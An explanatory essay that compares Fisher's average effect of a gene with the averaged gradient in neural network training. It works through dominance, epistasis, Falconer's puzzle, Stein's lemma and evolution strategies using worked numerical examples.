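# Gradients and the average effects of genes: how training and selection assign credit by averaging over context

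## What is being compared, and why does credit depend on context?

Natural selection and the training of neural networks both improve a complicated whole by changing its parts. The parts of an organism are its genes, and the parts of a neural network, a computer program that sorts photographs or continues a text, are adjustable numbers. Biologists and computer scientists worked out separately how the success or failure of the whole leads to a change in each part, and in both fields the answer involves an average. The geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher assigned an "average effect" to every variant of a gene, while the standard method of training networks assigns a "gradient" to every adjustable number. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2026) argues in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that the same elementary rule of calculus underlies both.

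### Genes, fitness and recombination

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops or functions. Its place on the chromosome is its locus. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), in its glossary entry *Allele*, defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA sequence at a given location. People inherit two alleles at most loci, one from each parent, which may be the same or different. An individual's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, across the whole genome or at the loci under discussion.

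In evolutionary biology, fitness means the number of offspring that an individual leaves, or that individuals of a given genotype leave on average, usually relative to the rest of the population. If carriers of one allele leave more offspring than carriers of an alternative allele, the first allele makes up a larger share of the next generation. Geneticists call this share the allele's frequency, and at the level of genes, evolution by natural selection consists of changes in these frequencies. But selection acts on whole organisms, so a fox that catches a badly camouflaged hare also removes that hare's alleles for good hearing.

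Recombination shuffles alleles during sexual reproduction. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair exchange segments, and each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from every pair. The offspring therefore has a combination of alleles that neither parent had. Frank stresses a consequence that mattered greatly to Fisher, which is that shuffling and mating change the frequencies of genotypes but not the frequencies of genes. For example, in a population of four simple organisms with one copy of each gene, two might carry alleles A and B and two the alternatives a and b. After recombination there might be one each of AB, Ab, aB and ab. Half the organisms now have pairings that did not exist a generation earlier, but A and B are each still present in half the population. Because alleles outlast their combinations, an allele that persists for many generations will have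 been in many different genotypes.

### Weights, loss and a training step

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which holds a number called its activation. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network of 13 units that tells pictures of dogs, bears and humans apart. Three units take in information about the picture, seven lie in the middle, and three give the answer. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up the signals that arrive, adds an offset called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function to get its activation. The toy network has 42 weights and 10 biases. Training adjusts both in the same way, so "weight" can refer to either, as can "parameter".

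Training requires a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. For each training picture, Donner and colleagues take the difference between the network's answer and the correct answer on each output, square these differences and add them up. They then average these sums over all the pictures to get the loss. The loss is a single number for the whole network, and it depends on every weight because the network's answers do.

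The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed by a very small amount. *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent* (2024) spells out that the slope for one parameter is calculated with the input and all the other parameters held fixed. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, reusing the results from the layer after each one, so a single backward pass yields the slope for every weight.

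In each training step, the program draws a small random batch of examples, runs them through the network, computes the loss and uses backpropagation to find the slopes, averaged over the batch. It then moves every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the move. The next step repeats this with a new batch, starting from the new weights.

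### The credit assignment problem

Training adjusts individual parameters and selection changes the frequencies of individual alleles, but the outcomes that drive these changes depend on the whole network or organism. Computer scientists call the difficulty of working out each part's contribution the credit assignment problem. The survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to know which moves were most responsible for a win or loss. For a network, the task is to identify the parameters that contribute most to better performance. In evolution, saying that selection "credits" an allele is shorthand for saying that the allele's frequency rises because its carriers leave more offspring.

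Credit is hard to assign because the effect of most parts depends on what the other parts are doing. If each part made a fixed contribution, observing it once would be enough. Coat colour in Labrador retrievers shows this dependence. One gene determines whether a dog's dark pigment is black or brown, and a second determines whether dark pigment reaches the coat at all. In a dog with a working copy of the second gene, replacing two black alleles with two brown ones turns a black coat chocolate. In a dog with no working copy, the coat is yellow either way. Geneticists call this kind of dependence between loci epistasis. The effect of a brown allele also depends on the other allele at its own locus, since a dog with one black allele and one brown allele has black pigment. A brown allele therefore has no definite effect on the coat until the rest of the genotype is specified.

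The effect of changing a weight also depends on context, because the weight is multiplied by the activation of the unit that feeds it. In the toy network of Donner and colleagues, a connection with a weight of 18 runs from a "paw" unit to the "dog" output. (They warn that the labels are a teaching device and that real units respond to much finer features.) For one picture, the paw unit has an activation of 0.17, so the connection adds 0.17 × 18, or about 3.1, to the "dog" score. Raising the weight by 1 would add another 0.17. The same change would add 0.9 for a picture that drove the unit's activation to 0.9, and nothing for a picture that left it at zero.

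The paw unit's activation depends on the picture and on the weights of the connections leading into the unit. Changing those weights would alter the effect of the weight of 18 even if the picture stayed the same. A weight's context therefore includes both the input and the other weights, much as an allele's context includes both the environment and the other alleles.

The dependence on other weights matters in practice because each slope describes the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, whereas an ordinary training step changes all the weights at once. In *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe such simultaneous updating as relying on outdated information. They compared it with a scheme that updates groups of weights in turn, recomputing the slopes as it goes. In three settings, including an eight-layer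 network trained on handwritten digits, updating in turn gave the lower loss early in training and simultaneous updating gave the lower loss later on. The two schemes would have done equally well if the weights acted independently. A small step that accounts for the latest changes can still end at a higher loss than one that ignores them.

### Judging rowers by their crews

The best-known everyday illustration of the problem comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A rowing coach has to choose a crew from a pool of candidates, but can only race whole crews against each other. So the coach shuffles the candidates into new crews every day and races them. After some weeks, the coach keeps the rowers who have been in the winning boat more often than others. A strong rower will sometimes lose because of weak crewmates or an unlucky wind, but such accidents tend to even out over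 enough races. In this analogy, the rowers are genes, the candidates for one seat are rival alleles at one locus, the boat is the body, and the daily shuffle is sexual reproduction.

Later in the book, Dawkins supposes that a crew has to coordinate by talking, and that some candidates speak only English and others only German. Neither group rows better, but mixed crews lose more often.

Suppose each boat has two rowers, and a pair with a common language finishes in 400 seconds while a mixed pair takes 410. If nine-tenths of a large pool of rowers speak English and the rest speak German, an English speaker will usually draw an English-speaking partner and average 401 seconds, while a German speaker will average 409. If nine-tenths speak German instead, the two averages swap, and if the pool is evenly divided, everyone averages 405. The rowers themselves are the same in all three cases, and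 their averages differ only because their likely partners do. Each average therefore describes a rower in a particular pool and cannot be carried over to another.

### Two averages that the analogy runs together

Selection makes an allele more or less common according to how its carriers fare on average across all the circumstances in which the allele occurs. Similarly, training raises or lowers a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss on average across the training examples.

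Both sentences contain the words "on average", which makes the two processes sound more alike than they are. Dawkins's coach averages over both the crews a rower sits in and the conditions on the day. An allele's carriers likewise differ in both the rest of their genotypes and their environments, and the allele's record averages over both.

Ordinary backpropagation averages over the inputs but not over the other weights. At any given step there is one network, and each of its weights has one value. In the rowing example, the coach would send a single crew out in every kind of weather and estimate, for each rower, how the average time would change if that rower pulled slightly harder while the rest of the crew rowed exactly as before. Every training step adjusts all the weights, but each gradient depends only on their current values, not on earlier ones. A few training methods deliberately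 vary the other weights, which brings them closer to the shuffled crews.

Frank writes that Fisher's average effects average over interactions between genes "as they occur in the initial population", whereas most methods of learning and optimisation evaluate changes in one set of parameters "while holding others fixed". He treats both as ways of isolating the effect of one part, and the parallel is sound at that level of generality. But it does not imply that the two quantities are equal, or that they go wrong in the same circumstances.

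The rowers show how much an effect in one context can differ from the average effect. With a given partner, speaking the right language makes a ten-second difference, but which language is right depends on the partner. Averaged over an evenly divided pool, neither language has an advantage. A coach who looked only at the averages would conclude that language made no difference, although it affects the result of every race. Unlike a weight, a language cannot change by a small amount, but the point does not depend on that.

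The same coach may still end up with a good crew. Once English speakers outnumber German speakers even slightly, they have the better average time. The coach keeps more of them, which improves their average further, and eventually the whole squad speaks English. If German speakers had been ahead at the start, the squad would have ended up speaking German. Dawkins drew much the same conclusion, that a coach who judges only individuals can arrive at a crew that works well together. So an average can miss an interaction completely in one population and reflect it in another. The remaining question is whether averaging loses anything that affects which alleles spread or what kind of network training produces.

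## What is the average effect of an allele?

The coach in Dawkins's analogy judges rowers by their records, which are informative because the coach reshuffles the crews at random. Suppose instead that two friends insist on rowing together, and one of them is very strong. The other will have a good record too, regardless of ability. To find out how good the second friend is, the coach would have to replace only that rower and see how the boat's time changed.

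Fisher made the same distinction for alleles. The average excess compares individuals that carry one allele with individuals that carry the alternative, much as the coach compares records. The average effect is the average change that would result from replacing the alternative with that allele. Fisher needed both quantities for his "fundamental theorem", a statement about how fast natural selection raises fitness. *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'* (Falconer, 1985) explains that the average excess determines how much selection changes an allele's frequency, and the average effect determines how much that change alters the population's mean.

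### Fisher's definitions

At a locus with two alleles, A1 and A2, an individual inherits one allele from each parent and so has one of three genotypes: A1A1, A1A2 or A2A2. Individuals with two identical alleles are homozygotes, and those with one of each are heterozygotes. The locus shows dominance if the heterozygote's trait value is not halfway between those of the two homozygotes. Unlike epistasis, dominance is an interaction between the two alleles at one locus.

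Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, explained the average excess using human height. He divided the population into two groups, one with all the A1A1 homozygotes and half the heterozygotes, and the other with all the A2A2 homozygotes and the remaining heterozygotes. The average excess is the difference in average height between the groups. Fisher meant this as an exact property of the population, not an estimate from a sample, so the averages cover every genotype and environment in proportion to how often each occurs.

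Fisher warned that other genes might contribute to this difference. Tall people tend to marry tall people, so an allele that increases height tends to occur with others that do the same. He estimated that this makes the average excess about a quarter larger than the average effect, so an allele with an average effect of 4 millimetres would have an average excess of about 5.

To define the average effect, Fisher imagined replacing a small proportion of the A1 genes in the population with A2 genes. The average effect is the resulting change in the population's total height, divided by the number of genes replaced. Fisher (1941), in *Average Excess and Average Effect of a Gene Substitution*, described it as the increase that would follow if an experimenter made the replacement "without change in the environment, or the mating system". Fisher wrote of an "actual increase" even though the experiment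 is imaginary, and Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, counted this among Fisher's most surprising uses of words.

The average excess is a correlation, since it describes which individuals carry which alleles in an undisturbed population. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (Lee and Chow, 2013) argues that Fisher meant the average effect to be the result of an intervention. In their example, mud in the yard is evidence that it has rained, but muddying the yard with a garden hose will not make it rain. Similarly, a stretch of DNA that has no effect itself but tends to accompany an allele for tallness has an average excess for height. Altering that stretch would not change anyone's height, so its average effect is zero.

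Lee and Chow support their reading by pointing to Fisher's long campaign for randomised experiments, which he valued because they separate causes from accidental associations. Price thought the ordinary statistical terms covariance and regression could replace both of Fisher's special terms. The two views give different answers when genotypes and environments are correlated.

Changing one gene still has different results in different genomes, as with the brown allele in Labradors. *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits* estimates that the human genome has roughly 10 million common single-letter variants. With three possible genotypes at each, there are three to the power of ten million combinations. Nobody could measure the effect of replacing an allele in all of them, so any single figure for its effect has to be an average.

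Fisher's 1941 paper also contains a formula for that average, based on least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. For a single locus, the average effect is the slope of the straight line fitted to a plot of each individual's trait value against the number of A2 alleles it carries (0, 1 or 2). The fitted line minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. When several loci affect the trait, the regression includes the allele counts at all of them. The average effect is then a partial slope, the predicted difference in the trait for one more copy of the allele among individuals with the same counts at every other locus.

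In symbols, let P, 2Q and R be the frequencies of A1A1, A1A2 and A2A2, and let y₁₁, y₁₂ and y₂₂ be their average trait values. Least squares gives the average effect α as

α = [P(Q + R)(y₁₂ − y₁₁) + R(P + Q)(y₂₂ − y₁₂)] / [P(Q + R) + R(P + Q)].

Replacing an A1 with an A2 has an effect of y₁₂ − y₁₁ in an A1A1 individual and y₂₂ − y₁₂ in a heterozygote. The slope is therefore a weighted average of these two effects.

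### A worked example

Lee and Chow give an example with 40 A1A1, 40 A1A2 and 20 A2A2 individuals. Changing an A1A1 individual into a heterozygote adds 3 units to the trait, and changing a heterozygote into an A2A2 individual subtracts 2. If the value for A1A1 is set at zero, the population looks like this:

| Genotype | Number | Copies of A2 | Trait value | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
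| A1A1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A1A2 | 40 | 1 | 3 | 1.57 |
| A2A2 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2.43 |

For the average excess, the A2 group contains 20 A2A2 individuals with a value of 1 and 20 heterozygotes with a value of 3, so its average is 2. The A1 group contains 40 A1A1 individuals with a value of 0 and 20 heterozygotes with a value of 3, so its average is 1. The average excess of A2 over A1 is therefore 1.

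With P = 0.4, Q = 0.2 and R = 0.2, the replacement that adds 3 units has a weight of P(Q + R) = 0.16, and the one that subtracts 2 has a weight of R(P + Q) = 0.12. The average effect is (0.16 × 3 − 0.12 × 2) / 0.28 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

Every replacement in this population either adds 3 units or subtracts 2, so none has an effect of 6/7. The fitted line is also highest for A2A2, although the heterozygotes have the highest value. Geneticists call the variation that such a line captures the additive variance. Here it is only about 22 per cent of the variation between genotypes, and the rest comes from dominance.

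Strictly, 6/7 is the average effect of a substitution. Fisher later gave each allele an average effect of its own, which is the expected change from putting that allele in place of a gene drawn at random from the same locus. Three-fifths of the genes in the example are A1, so putting in an A2 makes a difference three-fifths of the time. The average effect of A2 is therefore 3/5 × 6/7 = 18/35, and by the same reasoning that of A1 is −12/35. The gap between them is 6/7 again. (Lee and Chow interchange the two allele counts at this point, and so print −18/35 for A1 and 12/35 for A2.)

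### Falconer's puzzle

Falconer noticed that Fisher's imaginary replacement and Fisher's formula can give different answers. He took the replacement to mean choosing A1 genes at random and turning each into an A2. In Lee and Chow's population, 80 of the 120 A1 genes are in homozygotes and 40 are in heterozygotes. Replacing an A1 would add 3 units in a homozygote and subtract 2 in a heterozygote, so the average change would be 4/3.

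Replacing A2 genes with A1 produces an average change of −1/2 unit. Half of the 80 A2 genes are in A2A2 individuals, where the replacement adds 2 units, and half are in heterozygotes, where it subtracts 3. The opposite replacement, A1 with A2, produces an average gain of 4/3 units. Neither 1/2 nor 4/3 matches the 6/7 from the formula.

Falconer showed that the definitions agree if the population mates at random or if there is no dominance. The example meets neither condition. Random mating would combine 120 A1 genes and 80 A2 genes into 48 heterozygotes, but there are only 40. Falconer expressed such a shortfall as an inbreeding coefficient, F, which here is 1/6. He showed that the average excess equals the average effect multiplied by 1 + F, which here gives 6/7 × 7/6 = 1. Under random mating F is zero, so the two are equal for a single locus.

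Lee and Chow's answer to the puzzle relies on Fisher's condition that the replacements should not disturb the rules that combine alleles into genotypes. Lee and Chow measure those rules by the ratio λ = Q²/(PR), which compares heterozygotes with homozygotes. It equals 1 under random mating and 0.5 in the example.

Choosing genes at random disturbs this ratio. Six replacements in Falconer's proportions, four in A1A1 individuals and two in heterozygotes, would leave 36 A1A1, 42 A1A2 and 22 A2A2 individuals, and λ would rise to about 0.56. To keep λ steady, the experimenter has to make four replacements in A1A1 individuals for every three in heterozygotes (0.16 to 0.12). Lee and Chow follow seven such replacements one at a time, ending with 36, 41 and 23 individuals of the three genotypes and a λ of 0.508. The four replacements in A1A1 individuals each raise the trait total by 3 units, and the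 three in heterozygotes each lower it by 2, for a net gain of 6. In a larger population, the experimenter could keep λ as close to 0.5 as they liked.

This reconciles Fisher's two definitions only if λ is the right measure of the rules. Lee and Chow acknowledge other candidates, including F. If F stayed at 1/6 while A2 became slightly more common, the change in the mean would imply an average effect of 11/12 instead of 6/7. Fisher held λ constant in 1941, but the case for doing so is that it makes the experiment agree with the regression. Lee and Chow have therefore shown that Fisher's definitions can be consistent, but not that an experimenter told to keep the mating system fixed would arrive at 6/7.

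The answer is even weaker when several loci interact. Lee and Chow looked for a set of fixed ratios that would do for two loci what λ does for one, but their numerical test ruled it out. In one example, the predicted change in the mean was wrong by close to 12 per cent, however small the change in allele frequency. They settled for a looser condition, requiring only that the disturbances to the combining rules average to zero. This average gives more weight to genotypes whose trait values lie further from the regression's predictions, so an experimenter would need to know the genotypes' trait values before deciding which genes to replace.

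Lee and Chow's reconciliation also requires that no genotype be more common in some environments than in others. In a mixed sample of Europeans and East Asians, many alleles would appear to affect skill with chopsticks, because the two groups differ in allele frequencies and in how often they use chopsticks. A regression on the raw data would give those alleles nonzero slopes, but replacing them would not change anyone's skill. In such cases Lee and Chow prefer the definition by intervention.

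Selection can create this kind of confusion by itself. Lee and Chow simulated 20,000 organisms in which fitness was the chance of surviving to mate. Organisms with no copies of A2 had a genetic fitness of 0.4, and each copy added 0.1. The environment then added or subtracted 0.3 at random. Among newly conceived organisms, the regression slope was about 0.1, matching the true effect of each copy. The slope fell as organisms died, because those that survived with poor genotypes had mostly had good environments. The survival chances imply average fitnesses among the survivors at mating of 0.625, 0.68 and 0.75 for zero, one and two copies of A2. These averages differ by well below 0.1 per copy, although replacing an A1 with an A2 would still have added exactly 0.1 to an organism's fitness.

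### The same allele in different populations

The figure of 6/7 depends on the make-up of Lee and Chow's population as well as on what the alleles do. Suppose random mating rearranged the same 200 genes into 36 A1A1, 48 A1A2 and 16 A2A2 individuals. The trait values of the three genotypes would not change, but the average effect would be 1. If A2 then rose to 80 per cent of the genes, still with random mating, the average effect would be −1, because most of the remaining A1 genes would be paired with an A2, and replacing an A1 in such a pair with a second A2 lowers the trait.

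Interactions between loci have the same consequence. For example, new alleles A and B might arise at two different loci in organisms with only one copy of each gene. Suppose fitness is 1 with neither new allele, 0.9 with either one alone, and 1.2 with both. Adding A then lowers fitness by 0.1 in an organism without B but raises it by 0.3 in an organism with B.

Let q be the frequency of B, and suppose that carriers of A are no more or less likely than other organisms to have B. A fraction q of the replacements then add 0.3 and the rest subtract 0.1, so the average effect of A is

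0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.1.

The average effect of A is negative when q is below 1/4, zero when q is 1/4, and positive above that. If one organism in ten has B, the average effect is −0.06, and if half of them have it, the average effect is +0.1. A's effect in each genotype does not change with q.

The average effect of an allele also depends on how often it occurs with other alleles. Suppose A and B each have a frequency of 0.2, and half of the organisms with A also have B, instead of the one-fifth expected by chance. Carriers of A then have an average fitness of 1.05, against 0.9875 for the rest, so the average excess of A is 0.0625. The least-squares average effect, which allows for the extra copies of B among carriers of A, is about 0.045. If the alleles had the same frequencies but were not associated, it would be −0.02. An allele's average effect is therefore specific to a particular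 population.

Real genes behave this way. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* reports calculations for several traits of the wildflower *Mimulus guttatus*, using 200 sets of allele frequencies. If a locus made a fixed contribution, its average effect would be the same in every set. With dominance but no epistasis, the average effect would depend only on the allele frequency at that locus. When the calculations included epistasis, average effects also varied with the genetic background.

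An allele's average effect carries over from one population to another to varying degrees. Legarra, Garcia-Baccino and colleagues (2021), in *The correlation of substitution effects across populations and generations*, model the change in average effects as resulting from differences in allele frequencies, which they relate to the genetic distance between the populations. Average effects can also vary less than the individual effects they summarize. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* distinguishes an allele's effect in one person from its mean effect across a group. It cites findings that, among people of mixed ancestry, an allele's mean effect is highly similar whichever ancestral population the surrounding part of the chromosome came from.

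Frank points out that selection within a single population changes the allele frequencies on which average effects depend. Fisher dealt with this by widening the meaning of "environment". Price quotes Fisher's 1941 remark that a change in the proportions of two alleles "itself constitutes a change in the environment". In the two-locus example, if B became more common, Fisher would have said that the environment of A had changed.

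## What does a weight's gradient average over?

An allele's average effect is specific to a population and its mix of other alleles. Training computes a weight's gradient in a narrower context, a single network in which every other weight has one value and only the inputs vary.

Even in a network with two weights, letting one vary can completely change the average slope for the other. Under some conditions, however, an average effect and an averaged gradient are exactly the same quantity.

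### A mean over examples

Suppose there are n training examples, and ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i when the network's weights are w. The training loss L(w) is the mean of these losses. The slope of a mean is the mean of the slopes, so

∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w),

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each ∇ℓᵢ is a per-example gradient, and the same w appears in all of them. Their mean is a pointwise gradient, meaning that it describes the loss at one exact setting of all the weights.

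Consider a network that multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and the result by a weight w₂, so that its output is w₁w₂x. The correct output is x itself, so the network is right whenever w₁w₂ = 1. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the loss on one example is x²(w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. If the squared inputs average 1, the training loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2,

and its slope for w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂.

For example, inputs of 0.2 and 1.4 have squares of 0.04 and 1.96, which average 1. If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1, the two per-example slopes for w₁ are −0.02 and −0.98, and their mean is −0.5. The mean slope is negative, so a training step raises w₁.

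Backpropagation reaches this result by taking the error at the output, (w₁w₂ − 1)x, multiplying it by w₂ to go back one layer, and then multiplying by the input x. It uses the current value of w₂, so if w₂ were −1 instead of 1, the slope for w₁ would be 1.5 and the step would lower w₁.

The genetic counterpart is a population with no variation at the other loci. In the two-locus example from the previous section, the average effect of allele A was 0.4q − 0.1, where q is the frequency of B. The average effect is therefore −0.1 if no organism has B and 0.3 if every organism has it. In either population there is only one genetic background, so the average effect is A's effect in that background. It still averages over environments, just as the pointwise gradient averages over inputs.

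Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes that averaging over a batch turns gradient descent into a "quasi-population method". The population here consists of inputs. Every gradient in the batch comes from the same network, so a larger batch gives a better estimate of the pointwise gradient but does not average over other settings of the weights.

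### When the other weight varies

Now suppose w₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The slope for w₁ is w₁ − 1 in the first case and w₁ + 1 in the second, so the average is w₁. This is a weight-averaged gradient because it averages over a distribution of weight settings as well as over inputs.

A procedure that followed the average gradient would move w₁ to 0, lowering it if it was positive and raising it if it was negative. The network would then output zero for every input, with a loss of 1/2. Yet the loss is zero when w₁ equals w₂, whether both are 1 or both are −1.

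Ordinary backpropagation finds these partners, because the network it works on has one value of w₂. If w₂ stayed at 1, training would bring w₁ to 1, and if w₂ stayed at −1, training would bring w₁ to −1. In practice both weights move. Starting from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1 and taking small steps, they end at about 0.83 and 1.20, which multiply to 1. (Backpropagation has a blind spot of its own here. If both weights start at exactly zero, both slopes are zero and neither weight ever moves.)

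The arithmetic of the weight-averaged gradient is correct. The loss averaged over the two values of w₂ is (w₁² + 1)/2, which is lowest at w₁ = 0. Zero is therefore the best value for w₁ when w₂ is chosen by a coin toss, but a poor one when w₂ is already known.

If the coin is biased so that w₂ is +1 nine times out of ten, the weighted average slope becomes w₁ − 0.8, and the compromise shifts to w₁ = 0.8. The loss is then 0.02 when w₂ is +1 and 1.62 when w₂ is −1. Selection among the rowers who spoke different languages was similar, but it also changed the mix of rowers in the pool, whereas this calculation keeps the odds for w₂ fixed.

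### Mean fitness has a gradient

An allele is either present or absent, so we have to take the slope with respect to its frequency, which can change slightly. If alleles at different loci occur independently of one another, a population's mean fitness is a function of the allele frequencies, and the slopes of that function are the average effects.

The derivation is short for organisms with one copy of each gene. Let p be the frequency of an allele, and let W₁ and W₀ be the mean fitness of organisms with and without it. The mean fitness of the population is

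W̄ = pW₁ + (1 − p)W₀.

Because the alleles are independent, both groups have the same mix of genotypes at the other loci, and changing p does not alter that mix. W₁ and W₀ therefore stay constant as p changes, so the slope of W̄ with respect to p is W₁ − W₀. This difference is the average excess. It is also the average effect, because the regression has no associations between loci to correct for.

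In the two-locus example, with p the frequency of A and q the frequency of B, mean fitness is

W̄ = 1 − 0.1p − 0.1q + 0.4pq.

Its slope with respect to p is 0.4q − 0.1, which is the average effect of A found earlier by counting replacements.

In organisms with two copies of each gene, the same change in frequency requires replacing twice as many genes, so under random mating the slope of the mean trait value against gene frequency is twice the average effect. Lee and Chow used trait values of 0, 3 and 1 for zero, one and two copies of A2. If r is the frequency of A2, random mating gives a mean of 6r − 5r², with a slope of 6 − 10r. The slope is 2 when r is 0.4 and −2 when r is 0.8, twice the average effects of 1 and −1 at those frequencies.

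Selection moves allele frequencies up these slopes, though at different rates. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank shows that the change in an allele's frequency over one generation equals the covariance between carrying the allele and relative fitness. For independent loci in organisms with one copy of each gene, this works out as

Δp = p(1 − p) × (slope of W̄) / W̄.

With p at 0.2 and q at 0.5, the slope is 0.1 and mean fitness is 0.97, so A's frequency rises by about 0.016. The factor p(1 − p), the variance of the allele count, makes the change small when the allele is very rare or very common. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* gives a more general version, which multiplies the gradient of log mean fitness by a covariance matrix that depends on the genotype frequencies.

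The equality between slopes and average effects no longer holds when alleles at different loci are associated. Mean fitness then depends on how often the alleles occur together as well as on how common each one is, so its slope with respect to p is undefined unless we specify how the association changes with p.

In the previous section's example, A and B each had a frequency of 0.2, and half of the organisms with A also had B. So 10 per cent of the population carried both alleles, compared with the 4 per cent expected by chance. If that excess of 6 percentage points stays the same as A becomes slightly more common, the slope of mean fitness is −0.02. If instead half of A's carriers continue to have B, the slope is 0.1. The least-squares average effect, about 0.045, matches neither slope. Falconer's puzzle arose from the same ambiguity at a single locus.

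### A Gaussian population of networks

Weights can change by small amounts, so an analyst can compare regression slopes with gradients directly in a population of networks. Suppose there are thousands of copies of a network, each with slightly different weights w and a performance score F(w), where higher is better. The analyst could regress the scores on the weights, as Fisher regressed a trait on allele counts, to get a partial slope for each weight. The analyst could also compute the gradient of F at each copy's weights and average the results. If the weights have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, both procedures give the same answer.

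In symbols, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how much each weight varies and how far the weights vary together. For any distribution, the least-squares partial slopes are

β = Σ⁻¹ Cov(w, F).

For a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma adds that Cov(w, F) = Σ E[∇F(w)], where E stands for the average over the population. Combining the two gives

β = E[∇F(w)].

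The proof for a single weight uses integration by parts. Let f be the Gaussian density of the weight w, with mean μ and variance σ². The mean gradient is the integral of F′(w)f(w). Moving the derivative from F to f turns this into minus the integral of F(w)f′(w). Because f is Gaussian, f′(w) = −(w − μ)f(w)/σ². Substituting this gives the integral of (w − μ)F(w)f(w), divided by σ². This is the covariance of w and F divided by the variance of w, which is the regression slope.

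In the version that Bloem-Reddy teaches in *STAT 460/560 Class 16*, F need only be weakly differentiable. It can have kinks, which are common in neural networks, but not sudden jumps.

Geyer (2015), in *Stat 8931 (Aster Models) Lecture Slides Deck 5*, notes that the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold discovered the same identity independently. They applied it to traits such as body size. It implies that regressing fitness on several Gaussian traits gives the average slope of the fitness surface over the population. The traits can be correlated, because the partial slopes account for the correlations. Fitness does not have to be Gaussian.

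Geyer doubts that traits are jointly Gaussian in practice. A statistician can make one trait almost exactly Gaussian by replacing its values with normal scores, but Geyer points out that there is no such method for several traits jointly, and no way to check joint normality. He therefore expects regression slopes and mean gradients to differ in real data. This affects a good deal of biology, because least-squares regression is the predominant way of assessing the form of natural selection, according to *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models* (Morrissey and Goudie, 2022).

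If the score is w³ and w is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean gradient is 1, but the regression slope is 0.6. If w can only be −1 or 1, the mean gradient is 3 and the regression slope is 1. The slope then depends only on the scores at those two points, not on how steep the curve is at either. Alleles are also two-valued, so their average effects are slopes of mean fitness as a function of frequency and cannot be averages of pointwise gradients.

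Evolutionary biology has counterparts of both kinds of gradient. Lande's equation predicts how selection changes the average value of a trait. *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026) describes this average as moving on a fitness surface "smoothed by the phenotypic variance", meaning the variation in the trait. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) instead approximates fitness by a straight line around the average trait value and uses the slope at that one point.

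These two slopes can differ. Suppose fitness is exp(−z²/8), which peaks at z = 0, and the trait z is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The slope of log fitness at the mean is −0.5, but the slope of log mean fitness is −0.4, so selection on this population is a fifth weaker than the slope at the mean would imply. The smoothed version is subject to the restriction that Geyer emphasises, and *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) likewise stresses that Lande's equation relies on normally distributed genotypes.

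### Estimating the mean gradient by random perturbation

Training normally involves one network, so an engineer who wants a weight-averaged gradient has to create the population. The usual way is to take the current weights μ and add random noise σε, where ε is a list of independent Gaussian numbers and σ sets the spread. Let J(μ) be the mean score of the perturbed networks. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) derives the relation

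∇J(μ) = E[∇F(μ + σε)],

which means that the gradient of the mean score is the mean of the gradients. For a smooth F this holds for noise of any shape, because moving the centre moves every network in the population by the same amount. Only the link to regression slopes requires Gaussian noise.

Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that estimate this quantity without computing any gradients. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. At each step, the program makes n perturbed copies of the network, runs each one and records its score. It then estimates the gradient as

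(1/nσ) Σ F(μ + σεₖ) εₖ,

and moves the weights a little in that direction. The formula multiplies each copy's noise by its score, so noise that accompanied high scores has more influence. It is Stein's lemma in reverse, with a covariance between noise and score standing in for an average of gradients.

The method therefore works even when F has jumps and the pointwise gradient is useless. For example, a game-playing network may choose the same move after a small change in its weights but a different move after a slightly larger one. The score is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps. Salimans and colleagues describe the mean score as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original, in which the blurring has turned those steps into slopes.

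To see how the estimate works, take the two-weight network with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and σ = 0.1, and use minus the loss as the score. Suppose the program draws noise of 1 for w₁ and −0.5 for w₂. The perturbed weights are 0.6 and 0.95, and the loss is about 0.092. Salimans and colleagues pair each perturbation with its mirror image, which here gives weights of 0.4 and 1.05 and a loss of about 0.168.

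The first copy did better, so the slopes estimated from this pair are 0.38 for w₁ and −0.19 for w₂, which favor raising w₁ and lowering w₂. The true average slopes are 0.495 and 0.24. The estimate for w₂ has the wrong sign because w₂ happened to fall when w₁ rose. In other draws the two weights will rise together, and over many draws these coincidences average out.

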